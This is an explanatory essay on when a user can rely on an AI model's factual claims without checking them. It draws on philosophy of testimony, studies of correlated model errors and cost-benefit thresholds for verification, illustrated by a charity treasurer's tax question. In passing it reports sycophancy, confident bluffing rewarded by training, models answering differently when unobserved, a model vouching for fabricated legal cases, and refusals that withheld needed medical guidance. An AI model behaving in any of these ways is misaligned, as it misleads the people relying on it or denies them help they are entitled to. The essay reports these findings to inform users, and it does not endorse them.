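# When to Rely on an AI Model's Claims Without Checking Them

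## What it means to take a model's word

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. Well-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these models about subjects such as law, medicine and tax. Taking a model's word means accepting a factual claim it makes without confirming it from another source. Deciding when this is reasonable involves both an old problem, when to believe what others tell us, and a newer one, how to test machines whose workings the user cannot see. The question is most pressing for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, because they are right often enough that checking can seem like a waste of effort.

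Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks a model whether a new grant is taxable and gets a clear, two-paragraph answer that it is not. If the answer is wrong, the charity will lose £10,000. An accountant would check it for £200. She can file on the basis of the answer, pay for the check, or leave the money unspent for now, which risks missing the tax deadline and delays whatever the grant was meant to fund. Whichever she chooses, the charity bears any loss. On its campaign page *Spotting bad tax advice online*, the UK government reminds taxpayers that they are responsible for false information in a return "even if you got the idea from someone you trusted".

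A claim is any statement the model puts forward as true, so one reply usually holds several: that the grant is not taxable, that a particular exemption covers it, that the exemption is still in force. Reliance means acting or believing as if a claim were true because the model made it. Warranted trust is reliance that rests on good evidence that the model is accurate and honest about claims of that kind. A good outcome doesn't show that trust was warranted, because foolish reliance can also turn out well. Deference means letting the model's judgement replace or outweigh one's own. If the treasurer thought the grant was taxable and drops that view when the model disagrees, she has deferred. How far anyone should defer is disputed; *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), for instance, argues that a model's output should count as one reason among others and should not simply replace a person's judgement.

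An independent check confirms a claim by a method that does not depend on the model that made it. Asking the accountant is one such check. Reading the official guidance is another, provided the treasurer can follow it.

### Things that feel like a check

Asking the same model again does not count as checking its claim. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. For each question a model got wrong, the study sampled fifteen more answers with some randomness and counted how often all fifteen repeated the mistake. Larger models made far fewer mistakes that changed between attempts, but the mistakes they repeated every time did not get rarer with size. A common way to catch errors is to look for disagreement among a model's own answers. On these repeated mistakes, that method did about as well as a coin toss, and sometimes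 worse. The largest model had 72 billion parameters and all of them are old by now, so the rates may not carry over to newer models, but the reasoning still applies. If training has left a model with a wrong rule about grants, it will produce the same wrong rule tomorrow. The treasurer would therefore learn very little from getting the same answer twice, though a changed answer would be informative. Asking the model to verify its own work has the same problem, because verifying an answer takes the same capabilities as producing it, as *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out.

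Reading the model's explanation is not much better. The same system produces both the explanation and the answer, and it can reason correctly from a rule that does not exist. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to see a mind at work, credit it with superior understanding, and defer to it. An explanation can still give the treasurer something to look up. If it cites a page of guidance and she reads the page, her reading is the check. A citation she has not checked is less reliable than it seems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had fifteen models answer legal questions without web access and found that only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, while the others were the wrong provision or did not exist.

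A second model from a different company is a harder case. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of 153 Reddit accounts of AI legal advice, found that a minority of users compared answers from several models. Most of the accounts don't mention checking, though some of those users may have checked. A second model satisfies the wording of the definition, because its answer does not pass through the first, but models tend to share their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a large multiple-choice test and found that when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models. In the Colombian test, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote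 of all fifteen scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Tan and colleagues report that a large Llama model kept repeating the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model kept repeating a mistake. I don't think this contradicts the earlier finding as much as it seems to.

Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. A second model will often correctly answer a question that the first got wrong, but when it also gets the question wrong, it is likely to make a similar mistake.

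The treasurer's question has a yes-or-no answer, so two models that are both wrong will agree. Suppose each is right nine times in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about once in 80 times. If each model also missed half of the questions the other missed, it would be wrong once in 18 times. In that second case, agreement is still some evidence that the answer is right, but much weaker evidence than the treasurer might suppose.

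### Where the claims come from

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the kind of text people write. Spelling, grammar and the tone of a tax adviser recur across millions of pages, and the model learns them almost perfectly, but a particular fact may appear once or never. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this stage produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the paper predicts an error rate at least as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked one strong model of 2025 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong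 dates in three attempts.

Developers then train the model further on answers that people have rated or a marking scheme has graded. This removes many errors, including common misconceptions, but it can also encourage the model to answer confidently when it is unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the model can earn reward by sounding right. Most marking schemes give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of guessing correctly therefore scores an average of 0.3 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compare the result to students bluffing in an exam.

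Many products now also search the web or a fixed library before they answer. This supplies facts that training missed, but the model still has to find the relevant passage and apply it correctly. The UK government's GOV.UK Chat, launched in May 2026, draws only on official guidance. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that helps people who cannot pay for tax advice, tested it for *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). When asked about someone giving a house to a sister, the chatbot replied that no capital gains tax would arise. It left out the rule that generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value. The government's testing found the chatbot 90% accurate across all topics, but LITRG's much smaller sample of tax questions suggested lower accuracy.

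Nothing in this process makes a true sentence read better than a false one. Manrique and colleagues scored free-text answers separately for how directly they addressed the question and how well they matched an expert's answer. Across the fifteen models, those that scored higher on one measure tended to score lower on the other (a rank correlation of −0.46). The pattern is loose, with only fifteen models, and the strongest models of late 2026 were not among them. Still, anyone who judges an answer by how responsive it sounds is counting on a positive correlation, and this one was negative.

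### Depending on what one cannot check

This does not mean the treasurer must check everything, because people already rely on claims they cannot check. The philosopher John Hardwig made the classic case in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular harmless-sounding kind. He had no evidence for either belief, but he had reason to think that somebody else did. In Hardwig's formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. B's reasons concern whether A has done the necessary inquiry, which B may be unable to repeat, assess or even understand.

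Hardwig holds that B's belief is still rational. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and increasingly so as the society learned more, which seems absurd. Someone who worked everything out alone would have cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to others. Experts defer to others too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of its authors could not have said how a given number in the paper was produced.

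The treasurer probably cannot judge the accountant's reasoning much better than the model's, so by paying the £200 she moves her dependence from one source to another. (Hardwig says the same of asking one doctor about another.) But she gets better grounds for relying on the answer, because an accountant has usually passed examinations, answers to a professional body and has clients who would notice a run of mistakes. People trust instruments on different grounds. Few redo a calculator's sums, because it does one narrow job and long use has shown that it does it well. A language model has neither the accountant's credentials nor the calculator's narrow job, and philosophers dispute whether anything it does counts as inquiry.

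Hardwig also says that a layman may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or won't admit a mistake. He adds that such suspicions matter more to laymen than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself and will catch a dishonest colleague. The treasurer is in the layman's position, so the model's honesty matters more to her than it would to a tax barrister.

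### The advice to check everything

Public advice is mostly blunter than this. The same government campaign page tells taxpayers not to rely on AI without checking official guidance, and gives the example of chatbots that wrongly said VAT deadlines move when they fall on a weekend. LITRG's *Using apps, AI and online tax tools safely* suggests double-checking tax information with the tax authority or a professional adviser. Tshilidzi Marwala's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol* (United Nations University, 2026) recommends treating AI like a very capable junior analyst who never works unsupervised when the consequences are significant. This is sound advice for strangers, because a government cannot know which model a reader uses or how much is at stake, and the reader bears the consequences of a mistake.

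But checking often takes up most of the time spent on a task. A model can produce an analysis in moments, while establishing whether it is reliable may mean reading the sources or consulting an expert. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that this work is slow even when the analysis proves sound. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) shows how this limits the speed-up from using a model. If a task takes H minutes by hand, and with a model takes P minutes to specify, L to wait and V to check, the speed-up cannot exceed H/(P + L + V), however good the model is. Using figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, Lijo calculates a ceiling of 3.6 times for GPT-5 if an expert reviews every output. OpenAI's announcement said models worked roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper estimates a speed-up of between 1.12 and 1.39 times for GPT-5 when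 the expert also redoes whatever fails.

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that lawyers' duty to verify may cancel what AI saves them. He calls this a hypothesis, and a critic in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw (2025) objects that he offers no new evidence for it. The objection is partly fair. Lawyers use these tools for many things, and some outputs are quick to check. A lawyer can see at a glance, for example, whether a reworded letter keeps her meaning. The treasurer can't check the answer to her question so easily. If she is going to pay the accountant regardless of the model's answer, asking the model saves her nothing, except perhaps by helping her put the question more clearly.

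Skipping the check leaves the work to somebody else. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes to write without AI. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other accepts it because it looks good and finishes in six, with both errors still in the brief.

If "always verify" is a permanent rule, the model's accuracy stops mattering. Users have to check every answer from a model that is wrong once in ten thousand answers, just as they would for one that is wrong once in three. A person who can't afford an accountant and can't tell whether the official guidance covers her case has no way to check the model's answer. For her, following the rule means not using the model, even if its answer would have been better than any other she could get.

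The treasurer would be entitled to stop checking under four conditions. The model has to be accurate enough on questions like hers that risking £10,000 to save £200 makes sense. It has to be honest, meaning that its claims match what its internal evidence supports. If it answers differently when nobody can check, its score on questions people can mark is a poor guide to its other answers. Her trust has to rest on evidence of this accuracy and honesty, not on the model's persuasiveness, which would have worked equally well on her if the answer had been false. She also has to be ready to withdraw her trust if the model's record gets worse, so she needs a way to find out when it does.

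## Whether a model's say-so can justify belief

All four conditions assume that a model's word can be a good reason to believe something. Philosophers use the term "belief from testimony" for believing a claim on someone's word, and they disagree about what makes it reasonable even when the speaker is human.

### Hume and Reid

David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony deserves belief because experience shows that people's reports usually match the facts. On his view, a hearer needs reasons independent of the speaker's word to think the speaker reliable. Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, held that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, so a hearer may believe by default unless there is reason to doubt. Otherwise, a child would have to check that her parents were reliable before she could learn anything from them.

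*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) explains that both views still have defenders. Tyler Burge, on Reid's side, thinks a person may accept whatever someone presents to her as true, without evidence about the speaker, if she understands it and has no stronger reason against it. Goldman suspects that Hume's demand for such evidence is easier to meet than Burge supposes. A small child hears people talk about the cat or the toy under the piano and can see that they are looking at it too, so she learns early that people mostly talk about what they are in a position to know.

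The treasurer can't gather evidence the way the child does, because she never watches a model look at anything. She can use Hume's method by asking it about matters she already knows, such as how long a charity must keep its receipts, and counting the right answers. This gives her some evidence of how reliable the model is about receipts. She needs a further step to conclude anything about its reliability on the taxation of grants, because she can't check its answers there.

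Reid's view seems more favorable to the model, since a clear answer would deserve belief until something counted against it, but this default rests on facts about people. Richard Foley, whom Goldman groups with Burge, defends it partly by arguing that a person who trusts her own faculties should give some weight to the opinions of others because their faculties resemble hers. A model learned from human writing, but it arrives at its answers very differently from people. The default also gives way to reasons for doubt, and in a model's case these are publicly known, because training can reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Goldman imagines a driver resting with her eyes shut while a man nearby describes the passing cars. She may believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. A model is better placed than that man because its training covered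 a great deal about tax, but anyone who knows how it learned can't just assume that it has a sound basis for its answers. On either view, then, the treasurer needs evidence of how reliable this model is on questions like hers.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice, without becoming an expert herself, can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Suppose the model's answer to the treasurer is that the grant is not taxable, but a trustee who used to work in a tax office thinks it is. Goldman lists five things the treasurer could use to decide: the arguments on each side, agreement from other experts, appraisals of each expert's competence (including formal credentials), interests and biases, and track records.

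She can judge some of the arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can. The claim that an exemption covers this sort of income is esoteric for her, but she can check whether the official guidance has a page on grants. When she can't follow an argument, Goldman says she can judge the experts by how well they argue. An expert who rebuts every objection, and whose own objections go unanswered, probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish are weak signs, since well-coached witnesses have both. A model is always fast and polished. It can produce a rebuttal to any objection in seconds, even a sound one, so its performance in an argument is very poor evidence of what it knows, and she can rely only on the parts she can look up.

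Agreement with a claim doesn't always add evidence for it. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Ten thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. The same is true of fresh copies of the same model, and nearly true of models from different companies, which often make the same mistakes. Agreement still counts when it comes from someone who checked independently, such as an accountant who looked up the rule.

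Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify that a candidate has mastered the methods and basic facts they themselves accept. Models are tested too. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper written at Google, lists existing tests of legal and medical knowledge. An exam for people can be short because someone who passes a tax exam can usually handle other tax questions as well. A model's abilities are more uneven. It may do very well on one task and fail on a similar one, as Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, and the user may not notice the change. A pass therefore predicts less for a model than for a person, and no professional body can bar a model from practice.

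The interests that shape an answer are harder to see in a model than in an adviser. A model earns no fee from its answer, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* counts freedom from social and economic pressure in favour of AI systems. But the company behind the model wants the user to come back, and training on people's ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to shift answers towards what the user seems to want to hear. If the treasurer writes that she is hoping the grant is tax-free, her wording alone may bias the answer. She can ask an adviser who pays him, but no such question will reveal this bias in a model, because detecting it takes experiments.

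Of the usual grounds for trusting an expert, track records carry over best to AI models. A track record is the model's known rate of true and false claims on questions whose answers were later established. Researchers can put thousands of such questions to a model in a day, and all the model's users can share the result. Few accountants have a public record of nearly this size. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, adds that users can repeatedly try small variations of one question, which would be too rude with a person, and tell each other about the quirks they find. But the record has to belong to the model the treasurer is using, and companies replace their models often. It also has to come from the right reference class, the set of past claims similar enough to the new one to predict its reliability. A score on general tax questions may be a poor guide to the model's reliability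 on grants to British charities. Somebody competent also has to mark the answers, so the treasurer still depends on experts, though they can do the checking once for everybody.

### Speaker or instrument

Using a track record in this way treats the model rather like a thermometer. People form beliefs from a thermometer's readings without thinking that it tells them things as a friend would. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is more like the thermometer or the friend.

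Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, finds that neither theories of instruments nor theories of testimony account for beliefs people get from a chatbot. Ernest Sosa holds that trust in an instrument grows as it keeps giving good results. Keith Lehrer holds that the user must also be able to defend the instrument against objections. Both accounts suit a fuel gauge, where the user reads a needle and infers how much fuel is left. But a chatbot produces sentences, and Freiman thinks theories about reading signs don't deal enough with what a sentence means. Theories of testimony do cover sentences, but they assume a human speaker with a moral character. He therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief. Iizuka objects that nobody has worked out when a belief in this category would be justified, which is what a user needs to know when deciding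 whether to rely on a chatbot's claim.

Several writers deny that models testify. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a model's outputs don't come from a system that forms beliefs, weighs evidence or has anything at stake. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the products of people's testimony but lacks a speaker's standing, because it takes no responsibility for what it produces. By contrast, *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat a model's factual answers as testimony, and stop doing so only when the model describes its own inner states. That description is fair, but people can be wrong about whether those answers are testimony.

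Much of the disagreement is about what a speaker needs in order to give testimony. If testimony requires belief or responsibility, most philosophers would exclude models. Billy Wheeler, whom Iizuka discusses, requires only that the machine be able to deceive or withhold information as the situation demands. Iizuka doubted that the chatbots of the time could do this. Jennifer Lackey requires the statement to be reliable but doesn't require the speaker to know it. Her best-known example is a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because that is her job, and whose pupils learn it from her even though she doesn't believe it.

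The example of the teacher helps the case for models, but her lessons come from biologists who did believe them and who corrected each other's mistakes. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that being trained on human testimony supports a model's answers only if such corrections survive training. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than the details of who said something or what later cancelled it. If that is right, a model could reproduce the style of tax advice perfectly but lose the notice that withdrew a rule.

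Iizuka shifts attention from the machine to the user, who can take an output at face value or interpret it as they would an instrument reading. Someone who keeps her clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and believes it is 1:45. She can learn the time from the clock because its error is constant. Iizuka found ChatGPT useful for translating philosophy for a similar reason. It often gave the wrong Japanese word for a technical term, but he learned its usual mistakes and could correct them.

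A user who can't correct an output may still be able to tell good ones from bad. Let *a* be the share of a model's claims that are true, and *b* the chance that the user judges a claim correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Iizuka shows that the share of true claims among those she believes is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%, the formula gives 93%, so a discerning user can get accurate beliefs from a poor source. The treasurer is not good at judging tax answers. If she can do no better than a coin toss, *b* is 50%, the formula reduces to *a*, and her beliefs are exactly as accurate as the model's answers. Iizuka adds that treating the program as a person may weaken whatever ability a user has to screen its answers.

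### Reliable but not trustworthy

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI could be right most of the time and still deserve neither the trust people place in each other nor the trust they place in objects.

Trusting a person takes more than relying on him. Pritchard imagines a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client can rely on the adviser's figures without trusting him. Pritchard argues that a trustworthy informant must at least present what he believes to be true. He borrows Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution. A pupil who gave up creationism because of her lessons would feel betrayed on learning what she really believed. In his view, a language model has no beliefs to present because it understands nothing of what it produces, so he classes it with instruments such as thermometers rather than with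 liars. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree with him about whether models understand.

His argument about trust in objects has four steps:

1. Relying on a thing is appropriate only if it could not easily fail. Pritchard calls this safety.
2. Knowledge requires safety as well. A person doesn't know something if, forming her belief the way she did, she could easily have been wrong.
3. Generative AI is usually right, but it could easily be wrong.
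4. So generative AI is not trustworthy, and nobody comes to know a thing merely by trusting it.

A method with a high success rate can still be unsafe. Pritchard describes a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it very nearly fail on every jump. He thinks nobody should trust it. For knowledge, he gives the example of someone who believes her lottery ticket has lost because the odds are so long. She is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, since a few balls falling differently would have made her wrong. She does know it once she has read the result in a respectable newspaper.

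For the third step, Pritchard points to invented facts and sources, and to systems that describe one image correctly but fail on another that looks identical to a human (he cites work from 2019 on this). He also notes that a model usually withdraws a false claim as soon as a user challenges it, whereas a confused expert or a liar would tend to stand by it. He concludes that the model was never concerned with whether the claim was true, and borrows the term "epistemic indifference" for this.

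The usual reply comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Marchal and colleagues side with this view in a footnote, saying that a system needs neither understanding nor intentions for its outputs to be justified, provided it reliably tracks the truth. This answers the point about belief but not yet the one about safety, because Pritchard already grants that the outputs are reliable. The reliabilist has to add that the success rate is what matters, which is mostly right for the treasurer's decision. A sensible jumper would choose a shaky parachute that fails once in a million jumps over a sturdy one that fails once in a thousand. Pritchard's 99% parachute seems unacceptable largely because a 1% chance of death is unacceptable, however sturdy the parachute. The treasurer wants to avoid losing £10,000, and whether philosophers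 would say she *knew* the answer is a separate question.

Shakiness still matters because a failure rate holds only for the conditions in which someone measured it. A parachute that barely opens in calm air may not open in wind. Similarly, a model that is right about grants but changes its answer when the user mentions an irrelevant detail may fail when conditions change. Researchers can test for this by rewording questions the model got right and counting how many answers become wrong. Pritchard offers no such measurements, and his third step covers all generative AI on every subject, but a model could well be fragile on the tax treatment of an unusual grant and steady on the standard rate of VAT.

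His evidence about withdrawn claims is also weaker than he suggests. Karnatak and colleagues discuss *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it answered that they were. One case doesn't disprove a claim about what usually happens. But a model that retracts any claim when challenged will retract true claims as well as false ones, so a quick retraction shows little about how it came to make the claim.

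Pritchard accepts that a person can gain knowledge with a model's help if she also has independent support for the claim. Other philosophers are looking for a more direct way to gain knowledge from models. In a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco offered several accounts of how people might come to know things from generative AI.

*Caveat Usor*, a short 2023 paper, takes a middle position. It treats trust as an attitude of not questioning a source, and says that people can trust a machine this way as long as they stay ready to stop when it shows signs of malfunction. This works well when a car starts to rattle, but *Epistemic Deference to AI* points out that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, so users may get no warning that something is wrong.

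### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Even if the treasurer has good evidence that the model is better at tax than she is, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Some philosophers, notably Linda Zagzebski, hold that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* rejects this rule as applied to machines.

The argument for replacing one's own judgment with the model's is arithmetic. Suppose the model is right on 90% of yes-or-no tax questions and the treasurer on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over a hundred questions they will disagree on about 34, and the model will be right on 27 of those. If she always follows the model, she gets 90 right. If she goes with her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80. Giving her own view some weight therefore gets her ten fewer correct answers, even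 though it feels more responsible.

The paper responds with three objections that philosophers have made to deferring to human authorities, and argues that they apply more strongly to machines. An authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and a system's good record encourages her to assume that it has. People who defer completely can get stuck with a bad authority because they have given up the means of noticing that it is bad. They also lose their own grounds for belief, perhaps without getting any reasons in return.

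The paper's alternative is to weigh the output together with all one's other evidence. In practice, this means a user should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself, there are signs of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has relevant evidence that the system probably didn't use. This rule is closer to replacement than the name "total evidence" suggests. It gives no weights, and it has the same result as replacement when none of the four exceptions applies.

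Replacement and the total-evidence rule lead to different conclusions when a confident answer contradicts something the user knows well. Suppose the charity had a similar grant from the same funder last year. The accountant explained to the treasurer that it was taxable, and she paid the tax herself. The model's clear answer now is that this year's grant is not taxable. Under replacement, as the paper defines it, the model's verdict replaces her own reasons, including her memory of last year. If the model is right 95% of the time on such questions, she should be 95% confident in its answer and file. Under the total-evidence rule, she also counts the accountant's answer. If the accountant is also right 95% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, and nothing else favours either answer, the two answers cancel out, leaving a 50% chance that the grant is taxable. She should find out whether the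 rule has changed since last year, or pay the £200.

Her evidence might instead be a fact about the grant. She negotiated it and knows that the charity has to run twelve training days for the funder in return. She didn't mention this to the model, and its explanation assumes that the funder gets nothing back. A defender of replacement could say that the model is an authority on tax law and not on her contract, so she may keep what she knows about the contract. But her question depends on both the law and the contract, as most practical questions depend on both expert knowledge and particular facts. She should add the missing fact and ask again before she relies on the model's answer.

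Total evidence has a weakness too, because people feel sure of things that aren't true. If a treasurer is certain that charities never pay tax, the model's correct answer will conflict with something she "knows well". Even if her firm opinions about tax are right only 70% of the time, the figures above still favour the model by about four to one when the two disagree. The exception for new evidence is safest when she can name a fact that the model didn't have, rather than just feeling sure.

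According to the paper, few current systems have earned this kind of deference. The closest are narrow tools for reading medical images, which have been through clinical trials in a well-defined area. A general chatbot will answer questions on any subject, and its answers don't show whether it has been proven reliable on that subject.

### Two lists of conditions

Two papers from 2026 propose conditions a system must meet to deserve reliance. Marchal and colleagues ask for competence, falsifiability and epistemic virtue, supported by public and scientific institutions. Falsifiability means laying out a claim and its evidence so that someone could show the claim to be wrong. Epistemic virtue covers truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge and a readiness to revise. Karnatak and colleagues take accuracy as given and add three conditions, all of which a system must meet. Humility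 means showing users where the system's competence ends. Access means that users can inspect and challenge the basis of an answer. Resistance to epistemic injustice means not discounting what people know, or their need for an answer, because of who they are.

Parts of each condition are open to testing, and parts only describe the result that everyone wants.

| Condition | What researchers can test | What restates the goal |
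|---|---|---|
| Competence | Accuracy on questions with known answers, including recent changes | "Enough" competence for a subject, with no figure given |
| Falsifiability | Whether an answer gives its sources and what would overturn it | Reasoning that is sound and open to human judgement |
| Epistemic virtue | How often statements are false, and whether confidence matches results | A disposition to pursue accuracy |
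| Humility | Whether a warning survives when the user asks for confirmation | Making every important limitation clear |
| Access | Whether a cited source supports the claim, and whether users can establish this in the time they have | "Sufficient" information to judge an answer |
| Resistance to epistemic injustice | Whether the answer changes when only the user's name or job changes | Treating users as legitimate knowers |

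Some of these tests have found problems that an accuracy score would miss. Karnatak and colleagues cite a study of three legal research tools that gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Some answers cited real sources that didn't support the claim, an error that takes a lawyer much longer to discover than a citation to a case that doesn't exist. They also describe IatroBench, which put the same medical problems to five models in a patient's words and in a doctor's. The doctor's version got fuller guidance. The treasurer could try this by asking her question once as a volunteer and once as an accountant.

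IatroBench also shows that a test can miss harm when a language model grades the answers. Physicians rated many refusals as harmful for withholding help that the patient needed. A standard language-model judge found no such harm in 73% of the answers that a physician had marked as harmful.

The conditions that restate the goal are hard to use. Karnatak and colleagues define a trustworthy system as one that gives a user "adequate grounds" to rely on its outputs, check them, challenge them or hold back. But the treasurer was trying to find out whether her grounds were adequate. Karnatak and colleagues say their framework sets out principles and is not a measuring instrument. Marchal and colleagues sensibly want agreed levels of competence for each field before companies deploy these systems widely, but they leave others to set those levels.

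Karnatak and colleagues treat access as necessary, which raises a further difficulty. If the treasurer can trace each claim to its source and judge whether the source supports it, she can check the answer herself and hardly needs to take the model's word. If she can't, then under their framework, her reliance is unwarranted. The same reasoning would forbid her to rely on the accountant, whose working she can't judge either, and would rule out most of what Hardwig showed people reasonably believe. Access is very useful to anyone with the skill to use it. For everyone else, it could help if someone competent had inspected a sample of the answers and published the results.

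## How reliable a model must be, and how many checks show it

A published sample of checked answers would help the treasurer only if she knew what error rate to look for. That rate depends on how much a mistake would cost her and how much a check costs. The sums of money and probabilities below are illustrative, except where they come from a named study.

### When a check is worth its price

Let *p* be the probability that the model's claim is true, *L* the loss if she relies on it and it is false, *c* the cost of a check, and *d* the share of errors that the check catches. Relying on the claim costs her (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If she checks, she pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, so her average cost is *c* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*L*. Skipping the check is therefore cheaper when

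*d*(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*.

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents, and the right side is its price.

If the accountant catches every error, *d* is 1. The £200 check costs 2% of the £10,000 the treasurer would lose to a mistake, so she should skip it only if the model is right more than 98% of the time on questions like hers. If a mistake would cost £50 and a check costs £5, the model has to be right only 90% of the time. If a mistake would cost £1,000,000 and a check still costs £200, the model has to be right 99.98% of the time, which allows one error in 5,000.

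The less effective a check is, the less reliable the model has to be before skipping the check makes sense. If the accountant catches only 80% of errors, the treasurer can skip his £200 check once the model is right 97.5% of the time. This is because her money buys less protection, not because the model's answers are any safer.

*L* should include only the losses a check would prevent. If the grant is taxable, the charity owes the tax whether or not she checks, so the tax itself doesn't count. Penalties and money already spent on the project do. *L* also depends on which answer the model gives. If it had told her the grant was taxable, a mistake would mean overpaying, and she might get that money back.

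The same claim can therefore need a check for one purpose and not for another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that stored a delivery address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send routine documents there without asking, but should confirm the same address before sending something valuable.

The treasurer has to estimate *p*, and guessing too high is the more expensive mistake. If she thinks the model is right 99% of the time but it is right only 90% of the time, she skips the check, saving £200 but facing an average loss of £1,000. If she thinks it is right 90% of the time but it is actually right 99% of the time, she pays £200 to avoid an average loss of £100, and an unnecessary check can never waste more than its price.

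Lijo found the same imbalance in an experiment in which an AI model reviewed financial briefs that contained planted errors. When he told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts were wrong, though 30% were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When he told it the true rate, it let none through. Based on the times he had assigned to checks and repairs, trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later repairs.

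She could also read the official guidance, which might take £20 worth of her time and catch 70% of errors. If the model is right 95% of the time, that reading prevents an average loss of £350. If she finds nothing wrong, the chance that the answer is false falls from 5% to about 1.6%, which is under her 2% limit, so she no longer needs the accountant. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the general rule for systems built from AI models: a more thorough check is worth buying only if its extra cost is less than the loss, times the probability of an error it could fix, times the extra share of errors it catches. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy of this kind has two cut-offs. Answers that score above the upper cut-off on the cheap check are accepted, those below the lower one are rejected, and only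 those in between go to the expensive check.

### When to do neither

The treasurer can also leave the money unspent. If waiting costs *w*, she should wait when *w* is less than both the average cost of relying on the answer, (1 − *p*)*L*, and the average cost of checking it, *c* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*L*. With a model that is right 95% of the time and an accountant who never errs, relying costs £500 on average and checking costs £200, so waiting is best only if it costs less than £200. It could easily cost less than that when the deadline is months away and nobody needs the money yet, but not when staff are waiting for their wages.

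When the stakes are larger and the check is imperfect, waiting is more often the best choice. Suppose a mistake would cost £1,000,000 and the accountant catches 80% of errors. Relying on the model would then cost £50,000 on average, and checking would cost £10,200, nearly all of it from errors he misses. If waiting costs £5,000, the charity should wait without paying the accountant first. Even if he approved the answer, there would be about a 1% chance that it was wrong, an expected loss of about £10,400, which is more than the cost of waiting.

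Wang and colleagues prove more generally that as the loss from a mistake rises and everything else stays fixed, the best choice can move from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. If the check is imperfect, a large enough loss makes acting a bad choice even after a favourable result.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, divide the probability that a patient has a disease into three ranges. In the low range the doctor neither tests nor treats, in the high range she treats without testing, and in the middle range she orders a test because the result could change her decision. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* advises treating patients without the test when they are so likely to have tuberculosis that treatment would be the better choice even after a negative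 result.

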